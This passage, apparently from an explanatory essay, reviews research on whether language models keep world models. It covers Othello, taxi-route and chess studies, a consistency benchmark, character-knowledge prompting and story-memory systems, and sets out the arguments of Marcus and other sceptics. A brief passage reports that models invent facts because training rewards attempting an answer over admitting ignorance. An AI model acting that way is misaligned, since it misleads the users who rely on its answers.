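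They also tested the models on detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
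| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, as a system with a map might, but replacing one turn in a hundred ruined almost a third of its routes. This weakness could have been predicted from the model's low compression and distinction scores, but not from the measures in the first two rows of the table.

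Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's trips. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a nonexistent one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that led east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips by a model with a good map wouldn't produce these distortions.

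The model navigates better than its impossible streets suggest. It handled detours best of the models tested, still reaching its destination 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were random. Its compression score was only 50 per cent partly because the marking was strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and gave the pair a zero if there was a single mismatch. In a smaller run, lowering the probability cut-off from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raised the compression score from 46 to 79 per cent and hardly reduced the distinction score. Some of the failures therefore probably occurred because the probability of a legal turn fell just below the cut-off after one of the two histories.

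The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did much better, scoring 98 per cent on compression, 99 on distinction precision and 100 on distinction recall. Detours barely affected it. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0 on compression, 65 on distinction precision and 27 on distinction recall. With a tenth of its moves replaced, it completed only 5 per cent of games legally.

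One explanation is that random sequences show a model everything that is possible, while expert games and shortest routes show only what someone with a goal would do. Ordinary text is closer to the expert games. But the random datasets were also far larger, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. The championship model learned from about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million random games, and the shortest routes contained 120 million tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the random walks.

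### Steering a chess model into an illegal move

In a February 2026 chess study, Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it never continues a legal game with an illegal move. Nobody can check every game, so they built an opponent that searches for a counterexample. The study also includes a comparison with equal amounts of data.

The opponent plays white and the model plays black. After a game s, the opponent chooses its move a from the legal ones to maximise

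max over illegal replies b of P(b | s, a).

The opponent looks for the position in which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The opponent's own moves are always legal, so any error is the model's.

The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each on random, human and computer games, using four training methods. None was sound. One standard model, trained on 10 million random games, chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. But the opponent got it to make an illegal move in 97 per cent of games, and an opponent that moved at random did so in 67 per cent. When the model chose the moves for both sides and the researchers corrected white's illegal ones, the figure was 17 per cent.

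A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust when games began with ten moves from its training data, with the strongest opponent succeeding in just under 40 per cent of them. When games began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The model had learned to continue the kind of game people play, which seldom required it to apply the rules in their general form.

With 500,000 games of each kind, training on random games had no clear advantage over training on high-quality games. Against a random opponent, the standard model made an illegal move 95 per cent of the time when trained on random games and 82 per cent of the time when trained on high-quality games. Larger datasets consistently helped, which suggests that the amount of data explains at least part of the difference in the Othello and taxi results.

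The success rates are less damning than they sound, because a single illegal move makes a whole game count as a failure. Many models also failed suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games they had seen in training. These models didn't learn rules that hold for games of any length, but they may still have had a record of the board earlier on.

Balogh and Jelasity looked for such a record. Their probes could decode the board, but the decoded board had little connection to the models' moves. An opponent that tried to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible drew illegal moves less often than a random opponent did, against every model trained on random games. When it drew an illegal move from the standard model trained on 10 million random games, the decoded board correctly showed that move to be illegal 86 per cent of the time. Training models to report the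 board alongside their moves barely reduced the errors.

The chess and Othello studies examined different layers, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the Othello experiments, changing the represented board changed the moves, but Li and colleagues edited activations from the middle layers onwards. The chess probes read only the last layer, by which point the network may have finished using the board to compute its move. The chess result is good evidence that the information in the last layer has little effect, but it doesn't show whether a board in earlier layers does.

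### Orbits without gravity

A model of the world should also help with new questions about it. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity also explained the force behind those orbits and applied to much more than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

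Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented these quantities should have needed few examples to learn to predict the force.

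The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from every sample.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which had to infer the masses from positions. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the coordinates may contain too little information about that mass. This could explain errors involving mass, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance. The model also didn't need forces to do well in training, since Kepler's geometry is enough to predict an orbit.

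Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Othello models further to write out the whole board. The models often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. Such a model would confuse a travel card that has one ride left with a card that has two, because both allow the next ride. An Othello model can still play correctly later, because a transformer has the full list of moves available at every turn and can work out a missing detail when it affects which moves are legal. This resembles the boxes test, in which models seemed to gather a box's contents only once the question named that box.

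### From small models to general ones

The Othello experiments show that a network can learn to represent a state it never sees just by predicting the next token, but they don't show that this will happen for every state. Othello-GPT learned about one board from 20 million games, and the moves in each game completely determined the position. A general language model learns about many different situations from text that leaves out much of each one, and it may see few examples in which a particular detail matters.

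The failures don't transfer directly to chatbots either. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, whereas a chatbot's training text states Newton's law many times, and the chatbot can write the law down before calculating. That text also includes street names, addresses and descriptions of detours. This extra information might make up for gaps in what the chatbot learned from any one kind of sequence.

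In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on eight general models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 21 per cent on compression and 56 per cent on distinction recall. In the compression test, the model saw two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, then judged whether further statements could be true. It failed if its answers differed on any of five statements. If the answers were independent, a model that gave matching answers about 73 per cent of the time would score 21 per cent (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). GPT-4, which is now several generations old, was therefore inconsistent, but less so than its score suggests.

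### Illegal moves by general models

Chess provides more recent evidence. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general models a written description of a board and asked for the best move. The models didn't have to track anything, only to apply the rules to the position in the prompt. The researchers used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 that followed ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, the models suggested illegal moves at these rates:

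| | Known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also broke the rules in at least 70 per cent of the random placements. Claude's highest figure includes 200 answers that hit a length limit, and without them it was 54 per cent.

The rules are the same in all three columns, so a player who applied them to the board should not do so much worse in the last one. In a known opening, a model can repeat a common move without working out whether it is legal. But strange positions may also be harder in other ways. In one example, GPT-5 overlooked that white's king was in check, which made most moves illegal. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on the same positions, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase would also occur with human players.

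Reasoning helped a great deal. The study scored each move by how much it weakened the player's position and gave every illegal move the maximum penalty of 1,000. With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5's average penalty on random placements was 299, so at most 30 per cent of its moves were illegal, even if all its legal moves were perfect. It used about 17,000 tokens per move.

Language models sometimes fail at chess for reasons that have little to do with the board. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models could ask for a list of legal moves before choosing one. Models without reasoning still lost 72 per cent of their games against an opponent that moved at random because they repeatedly gave invalid commands or moves, or never made a move. Reasoning models lost 24 per cent of their games in these ways, and o3 with medium effort won every game.

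The newest models can play whole games of chess at a respectable level. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates GPT-6 Astra's rating at 1996 after 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2's at 1867 after 11, both with high reasoning effort. It also lists 99.5 and 98.2 per cent respectively, which appear to be the shares of their moves that were legal. If so, and if errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra would attempt an illegal move within 40 moves in about 18 per cent of its games, and Claude Fable 5.2 in about half. The ratings also don't show how either model would cope with randomly placed pieces, because whole games contain only positions that real play can reach.

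## Do more reasoning and written records remove the errors?

A model that almost never picks an illegal chess move on any given turn can still be quite likely to pick one during a game, because every move is another chance to fail. The same happens with everyday questions. More reasoning makes most models more consistent, and a written record of who knows what prevents many errors, but neither prevents every error. A record helps only if it is correct and what the model writes next agrees with it.

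### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by researchers at Google in November 2026, measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names or the layout of a picture. In one family, the model must list the colours of particular letters on a multicoloured sign. About 58 per cent of the questions include an image, and the rest are text only.

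The researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. They began with errors that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions testing the same skills. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and simple enough that a failure would look absurd. At least one model had to fail each variant too. The error rates therefore don't describe ordinary use, where people aren't choosing questions to trip up a model.

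Four people answered each original question without tools. The researchers dropped families whose original question fewer than three of the four got right, as well as families with ambiguous questions. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the remaining originals. This figure somewhat overstates human accuracy, because the researchers used the same answers to choose which questions to keep.

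Eighteen models then answered every question six times. The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. A question scores 1 if the model got it right all six times, but 1/3 if it got it right five times, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries leave out the wrong one. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one error in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

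Small error rates add up quickly under this rule. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has about an 85 per cent chance (0.99¹⁶) of getting all 16 answers right if the answers are independent. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. The middle column below shows what each model would have scored if every try had carried the same independent risk of error.

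| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right, if errors were spread evenly | All 16 right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

The actual scores are much higher because the errors were not spread evenly. They fell mostly on particular questions that a model failed repeatedly.

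The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. The human raters answered each original question once and never saw the variants. Someone who was right 90.8 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. People's errors would probably cluster too, but nobody measured this. On a single try, the first five models in the table beat the human average.

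### Questions that models fail every time

The researchers conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these questions, because the models solved nearly every family of questions at least once in 16 tries. This standard is easy to meet. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right only 38 per cent of the time on a single try but scored 89 per cent by this standard. A model can also meet the standard by solving three questions in a family, even if it always fails the fourth.

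That pattern is common. Among the top 12 models, between 61 and 85 per cent of the families with any errors had them in only one of the four questions. Failing one question was also only weakly related to failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8 per cent chance of getting all four tries at a question right. If success on one question were unrelated to success on the others, it would pass 0.938⁴, or 77.4 per cent, of families. It passed 80.5 per cent. A model that lacked the skill a family tests should have failed all four questions in that family far more often.

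Chance doesn't fully explain the errors either. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-answer score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. The share was higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, because nearly all of its 2.2 per cent error rate came from questions it almost never got right. Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 errors in 108 tries on that variant, and only 11 errors across the other three questions. The variant had passed a manual check for ambiguity, but a flaw that the reviewers missed could produce the same result.

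So the models usually have the general skill, but something about a particular question stops them from applying it. Results in Zhang's role-play scenes were similarly sensitive to detail. With a new data layout, Gemma-4-31B went from almost never revealing a hidden fact to almost always revealing it.

Of the wrong answers, 8 per cent (less than 1 per cent of all tries) were errors like those with altered riddles, where the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. The 8 per cent figure is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the 18 models, classified the errors. It also doesn't show how likely a model is to fail an altered riddle, since most of the exam's questions weren't of that type. Errors in visual perception were far more common, accounting for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

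### What extra reasoning changes

The researchers ran each of the 18 models at a low reasoning effort and at the highest effort they tested. The table shows how the 16-answer score changed, in per cent, for five of the models, and the average number of reasoning tokens per answer.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | All questions | Maths and procedures | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
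| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 35.3 → 67.6 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 34.5 → 78.1 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 74.3 → 92.4 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 88.9 → 88.9 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 63.1 → 80.5 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 63.1 → 83.7 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 → 5,162 | 61.1 → 63.0 | 72.8 → 75.2 | 76.3 → 79.6 | 51.9 → 51.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 86.8 → 85.8 | 95.8 → 97.5 | 88.9 → 83.3 | 81.8 → 77.3 |

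The last two models gained little or nothing, but they were already writing hundreds of tokens at "low" effort, while the other three wrote a sentence or two at most. Gemini 3.6 Flash gained most from the first stretch of reasoning. It scored 8 per cent with no reasoning, 37 per cent with about 1,000 tokens and 45 per cent with about 3,500. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the results, however. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote about 750 tokens at low effort and still gained 31 points from writing more. AI companies also count tokens differently.

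The extra reasoning made GPT-6.2 Astra more reliable on questions it could already solve. Its chance of solving a question at least once in four tries was 97.9 per cent with or without the extra reasoning, but its chance of solving it all four times rose from 90.7 to 97.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also began to solve questions that it had almost always failed, and its chance of at least one success in four tries rose from 86.4 to 94.5 per cent.

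Reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Averaged over the 18 models, the 16-answer score rose by 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions and by 18.7 on tracking an object through a series of moves, but by only 1.9 on counting objects in a picture. A likely reason is that writing out the steps helps a model apply a rule to facts it has read correctly. If the model has misjudged where an arrow points, more writing mostly builds on the mistake.

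By this logic, reasoning should help with a scene like the one on the platform, where all the relevant facts are in words, but the results reported earlier were mixed. High reasoning effort nearly stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 from leaking foreign speech in Zhang's scenes, but it raised GPT-5's score on Yang and colleagues' next-action test by only one point. The exam's questions specify the task, whereas a story about Mark and his dog includes no instruction to consider what Mark knows. A model can therefore reason at length about the injured stranger without checking whether Mark has seen this person.

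A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. The exam's error analysis found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from the smallest models.

### Writing out what a character does not know

PICTURE, a method that Jeon and Lee published in August 2026, uses two prompts. With the first, the model reasons step by step about which events a character does and doesn't know about. With the second, it answers the original question using what it has just written.

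In one test story, Liam is in a front yard with two others, and a radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. Under PICTURE, GPT-3.5 went through the events one at a time, stated that Liam didn't know about the move, and correctly answered that he would look in the crate.

SimToM, the main competing method, has the model delete the events that the character missed and then answer from what is left. GPT-3.5 deleted everything except the sentences about Liam's arrival and departure. This removed the information about where the radish had been, and the model answered "bottle". Jeon and Lee checked 50 such questions. In 18 per cent of them, the model using SimToM kept an event the character had missed, and in 30 per cent it deleted one the character knew about. With PICTURE, the rates were 2 and 6 per cent.

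Across three tests and four models, PICTURE beat the best rival prompt on false-belief questions by an average of 7.3 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 77 per cent on FANToM's false-belief questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 92 per cent with PICTURE. Jeon and Lee also found gains in three small models released after GPT-4o, but they didn't test any of the leading models of 2026.

The model has the full story under both ordinary prompting and PICTURE, so the gain must come from how it uses the story. A further experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from simply mentioning the character's perspective. On a test called ToMi, GPT-3.5 got 84 per cent of the false-belief questions right with PICTURE. When Jeon and Lee replaced the question about the character's knowledge with "It's a beautiful day", it got 58 per cent. When they told it to completely ignore what the character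 thinks, an instruction that still mentions the character's perspective, it got 77 per cent.

The remaining errors had a different cause. Jeon and Lee examined 50 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers under PICTURE, and in 80 per cent of them the model had incorrectly described what the character knew, often because it had confused the order of events.

PICTURE's success is compatible with Zhang's finding that removing hidden facts from the prompt stopped characters from repeating them. Zhang's software used an accurate record to delete the facts, while SimToM relies on the model to decide what to delete. When Jeon and Lee added a deletion step to PICTURE, GPT-3.5's score on FANToM's false-belief questions fell from 58 to 35 per cent. More elaborate systems can delete events more successfully, and one of them beat PICTURE on FANToM, scoring 65 per cent.

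### Memory limited to one character

PICTURE works out what a character knows each time a question comes up. *Staying In Character*, by Tang and colleagues, prepares this information in advance for whole novels. A language model splits each book into scenes and writes a first-person summary for every main character who was present. It also extracts facts and tags each one with the characters who would know it, either because they took part in the event or observed it, or because the fact is common knowledge in the story's world or within an organisation they belong to. The researchers then checked the facts and tags against the text.

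To answer a question in character, the model first recalls relevant scenes from that character's memory. It then writes smaller questions about what is missing and searches only the facts the character could know. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini in per cent, including the refusal rates mentioned earlier.

| Version | Answers what the character could know | Declines what the character could not know |
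|---|---|---|
| No search | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary search of the book | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| Full system | 68.1 | 81.2 |
| Full system, tags ignored | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Full system, tags assigned at random | 30.5 | 77.2 |
| Full system, no scene memories | 79.6 | 47.0 |

GPT-5 mini was worse at declining with ordinary search, which put the forbidden answer in the prompt, than with no search. But it also failed to decline most of the time without search, so controlling the prompt deals with only one source of the error.

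A high refusal rate can be misleading. With random tags, the model declined to answer almost as often as with the correct tags, presumably because it often couldn't find the fact it needed. Only the first column shows that it also failed to answer most of the questions the character should have been able to answer.

### Records of a whole story

The records for a new story have to grow as the model writes. In *Remember Me*, Tan, Campanell and colleagues used a story graph, which stores characters, places and objects as points and the relationships between them as labelled lines. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a chapter, then extracted its characters and relationships and added them to the graph. It wrote the next chapter from the graph and up to three of the most recent chapters.

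The study compared 50 stories written this way with 50 written without a graph. On average, a chapter contained 69 per cent of the characters from chapter 1, compared with 62 per cent without the graph. For relationships, the figures were 29 and 20 per cent. However, the study measured whether characters and relationships reappeared, not whether the story was consistent, so a dead character who reappeared by mistake would raise the score. The statistical tests treated chapters from the same story as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

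A graph like this wouldn't necessarily prevent Mara's error. It could link Theo to the glove and Mara to Theo, but it has no entry showing that she doesn't know his name. It might also make the error more likely, because it repeats Theo's name in the prompt.

Graphs can also take a lot of computation to maintain. According to Wan and Chen, the DOME system makes thousands of calls to its memory for a story of 10,000 words. Their own system uses a shorter record with fixed types of entry. It replaces a character's entry when something changes, lists each unresolved plot thread until the story resolves it, and lets the writing model look up the original text. This should help with errors like Dr Vale's shifting birth year.

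*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) presents NarraWorld, a system that keeps a separate record for each character. In its example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and someone moves it to a hollow book while he is out. The key is then in the book in the record of the world, but still in the drawer in Leo's record. Two more records hold unresolved plot threads and possible continuations. After each new passage, the system adds the passage's events, notes when each fact started and stopped being true, and works out which characters saw or heard about each event. Before the next passage, a planning step selects the entries the scene needs.

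GPT-5 wrote 200 stories with each type of memory, using tasks from ConStory-Bench. The scores are the number of errors per 10,000 words, across the benchmark's 19 types of error.

| What the writing model received | Score from the AI judge | Score from human readers |
|---|---|---|
| NarraWorld's records | 0.185 | 0.095 |
| The full story so far | 0.200 | 0.096 |
| Graphiti, a graph memory | 0.385 | 0.289 |
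| Outline, summary and latest passage only | 1.350 | not reported |

NarraWorld clearly beat the other memory systems but not the plain text of the story. Across 200 stories of about 10,000 words each, the difference between 0.185 and 0.200 is about three errors, and human readers found no real difference. When a story fits in the context, a good record seems to help overall consistency little more than the text itself does. The large gap between these two versions and the last row suggests that many errors occur because the model no longer has the relevant facts.

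The scores are more useful for comparing memories than as error rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge both here and in Wan and Chen's study, but there it reported more than 25 times as many types of error per 10,000 words, in stories by GPT-5.6 Luna. Different writing models are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the judge's instructions and procedure may matter as much as which model does the judging. This makes the choice of judge less likely to be the main reason for the disagreement between studies described earlier.

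The benefit of the character records is clearer in stories of at least 40,000 words, which the judge scored for quality. Without these records, NarraWorld's score fell from 90.2 to 86.0 out of 100. It fell further, to 81.1, when the system stopped grouping events into scenes and plotlines. These scores cover coherence but also qualities such as pacing and dialogue, so they don't show how many knowledge errors the records prevented.

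### Checking the prose against the record

Programs that plan stories with formal logic are older than language models. Such a planner keeps a list of what is true and allows a character to act only when the action's conditions are met, so the plan cannot contain an impossible event. In *The Tomato Festival* (2024), Dueifi and Eger had ChatGPT turn plans from a planner called Glaive into prose, one chapter per step.

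The models didn't always follow the plan. In one step of the plan for a Western, Robbie picks Sally's pocket, but GPT-3.5 wrote that they picked pockets together. In another version, GPT-4o put the bank robbery in chapter 3, then added an escape on a pirate ship and a search for a magical artefact, neither of which was in the plan. When Dueifi and Eger supplied a list of names, the models sometimes used them at first and then went back to their usual ones. The models are old, and the study didn't measure whether planning reduced contradictions overall. It does show that an accurate record of the situation isn't enough if nothing makes the model follow it.

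The ConWriter system, by Li and colleagues, adds a check after each scene. Before writing a scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what must not happen. For example, if Theo introduced himself to Mara in the platform scene, the list might include that she doesn't know his name at the start, knows it by the end and must not use it before he tells her. After writing, the system checks for violations and rewrites only the sentences that cause them. It updates its record once the scene passes.

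At a target length of 3,000 words, ConWriter reduced GPT-5's score on ConStory-Bench from 0.314 to 0.068, a drop of 78 per cent. But Li and colleagues tested only 20 stories, and these scores appear to represent two errors without ConWriter and one with it. ConWriter's stories were also over 50 per cent longer, which lowers the error rate even if the number of errors stays the same. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing, because its score fell from 1.066 to 0.134, or from about ten errors to one.

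DOME, which uses a graph but doesn't check each scene in this way, roughly halved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors but raised Qwen3.5-Plus's from about one to six. A poorly maintained record can evidently introduce errors.

ConWriter's checks depend on a list of the right conditions, and the language model writes that list as well as the story. "Mara must not use Theo's name" is easy to check once it is on the list, but the scene establishes only that the two have never met. If the model doesn't infer from this that Mara can't know his name, the check may pass a line in which she uses it.

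## Do these errors show that models only match surface patterns?

Sceptics often treat a line like Mara's as proof that a language model has no picture of the scene it is writing. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that tracked the situation would not make this mistake.
2. The model makes this mistake.
3. Therefore, the model does not track the situation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and earlier sections give many examples of the second premise. The first premise is weak because people track situations and still make such mistakes. More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's poll chose to walk to the car wash. Two professional novelists found fewer than one in five of the errors that researchers had planted in stories, yet nobody would say that they can't follow a plot. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to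 overlook errors when judging what people are capable of, but not when judging what models are capable of.

The first premise becomes plausible if it is restated as "a system that tracked the situation and always used what it had tracked would not make this mistake." But then it follows only that the model either doesn't track the situation or doesn't always use what it has tracked.

Errors can still make one explanation more likely than another, depending on how people found them. Suppose a system that tracks situations gets 2 per cent of scenes wrong, while one that only matches patterns gets 60 per cent wrong. The second system is then 30 times as likely as the first to get a randomly chosen scene wrong, so an error in such a scene favours the pattern-matching explanation. But if someone tries 500 scenes and posts one failure online, we learn almost nothing from it, because both systems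 would almost certainly fail at least once.

### The case against world models

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of entities. Traditional software has one by design. Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s, for example, kept a record of the board and updated it after every move. Marcus argues that people reading a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy* similarly build up a record of a boy, a wallet and a Mr Thompson. He says nobody can point to the place in a language model where everything about Mr Thompson is stored.

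Marcus's main evidence is chess. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but in a game a reader sent him, it moved a queen over a knight. In *LLMs are not like you and me*, he adds that models can't reliably use a world model even when given one, such as the rules of chess.

The queen example is equally consistent with ChatGPT having learned the rule but failing to apply it. This difference matters little to Marcus, because he counts reliability as part of having a world model. His definition is close to the strong sense used earlier, in which information about the situation has to govern what the model writes.

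His claim about storage is too sweeping. In the experiments with Carla's coffee, researchers found where a model stored the link between a character and a drink, and changed its answer by altering the activations there. But he has a point about persistence, since the models in the boxes test seemed to gather facts only when a question required them. That may not be a defect, because the text stays in the context and a model can go back to it, much as a person can check their notes instead of memorising them.

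Marcus has since changed his position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), he wrote that this model can build symbolic world models "to some unknown extent". The evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on the state of each puzzle and what each control did. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated and said the key question was now how robust the ability is. However, these notes are written records, so they don't show what the model represents when it writes a line of dialogue without them.

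The programmer Yossi Kreinin makes a more limited claim in *LLMs aren't world models* (2025). He accepts that models learn some things about the world but says they do so only "by accident", because their training rewards predicting text. He argues that knowing where the pieces are on a chessboard would help very little with predicting moves or commentary, so he sees no reason for a model to learn it. When he played against a model using deliberately weak moves that it was unlikely to have seen, it lost track of the board by the ninth move.

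The chess evidence is now out of date, at least for ordinary games, in which the strongest models rarely choose an illegal move. This also undermines Kreinin's prediction that language models will never manage large code bases on their own, which he based on their inability to track chess pieces. His general point still applies to Mara, because a model could become very good at predicting fiction without learning to track reliably who has met whom.

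The essay *Epicycles All The Way Down* supports this with Gold's theorem, a result from learning theory. Roughly, if the set of possible rules is rich enough, no learning method is guaranteed to find the right one from correct examples alone. Published fiction consists mostly of correct examples, such as strangers talking without using each other's names, and rarely includes a wrong line marked as wrong. The theorem doesn't rule out a model finding the rule, and the essay accepts that this sometimes happens. Developers can also supply the missing wrong examples by training models on graded answers.

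### Many partial models

David Manheim takes a middle position in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*. He thinks language models contain many implicit models of the world, some comparable to those people use, but switch between them incoherently.

Switching between simplifications is not a fault in itself. Manheim points out that a biologist thinking about a hormone uses rules of thumb about its effects, not the physics of its atoms. Part of having a coherent model is knowing which simplification suits the problem. He argues that a language model may choose one because of how a question sounds. He suspects that a language model that can calculate the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the *Harry Potter* books, has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality.

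A reader objected that the model in Manheim's example had said bludgers belong to the *Harry Potter* universe. The reader thought invented facts were better explained by training that rewards a model for attempting an answer rather than admitting ignorance. Manheim agreed that his account doesn't explain everything.

The effect of layout on Gemma-4-31B in Zhang's scenes could arise if the model had several partial pictures of who had heard what and the layout determined which one it used.

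*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes that the partial mechanisms operate at the same time, in a "motley mix" of memorised text, crude rules of thumb and general procedures that all contribute to the next word. When Claude 3.5 has to name Michael Jordan's sport, for instance, one pathway raises the probability of sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball.

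A model can make an error even when one of its mechanisms handles the problem correctly. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, whose validity depends only on their logical form. Researchers found a circuit that processed this form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument from the premises that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, because those premises are absurd.

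The car-wash results look like such a mixture, with the short distance often outweighing the purpose of the trip. GPT-3's story about Sally may be another case, since the detail that she has no arms may have made "waved" less likely without ruling it out.

### Having an ability and using it

Since the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence (what a person is able to do) from performance (what the person does on a given occasion). A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that when researchers apply this distinction to models, they suspect a model of passing a test without the ability, but rarely consider that it might have the ability and still fail.

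Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. One is that the test also demands another skill. For example, asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence also tests whether it can comment on grammar. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities they give the two sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about theory of mind, noting that a model that can't answer a false-belief question in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

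A model may also make these errors because it does too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another, as in the syllogisms. If the model has the relevant ability, such interference seems the most likely explanation for Mara's line. The binding of name to person would have outweighed whatever the model had worked out about what she knows.

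Kreinin rejects this kind of defence. One model wrongly told him that the image editor Krita uses no mathematical formula to blend layers in its normal mode. He accepts that a better prompt could get the model to explain the formula, but says this shows only that it can put the right words after the question. He writes that people also do worse at work than in interviews, but that they would get the answer right for a million-dollar bonus.

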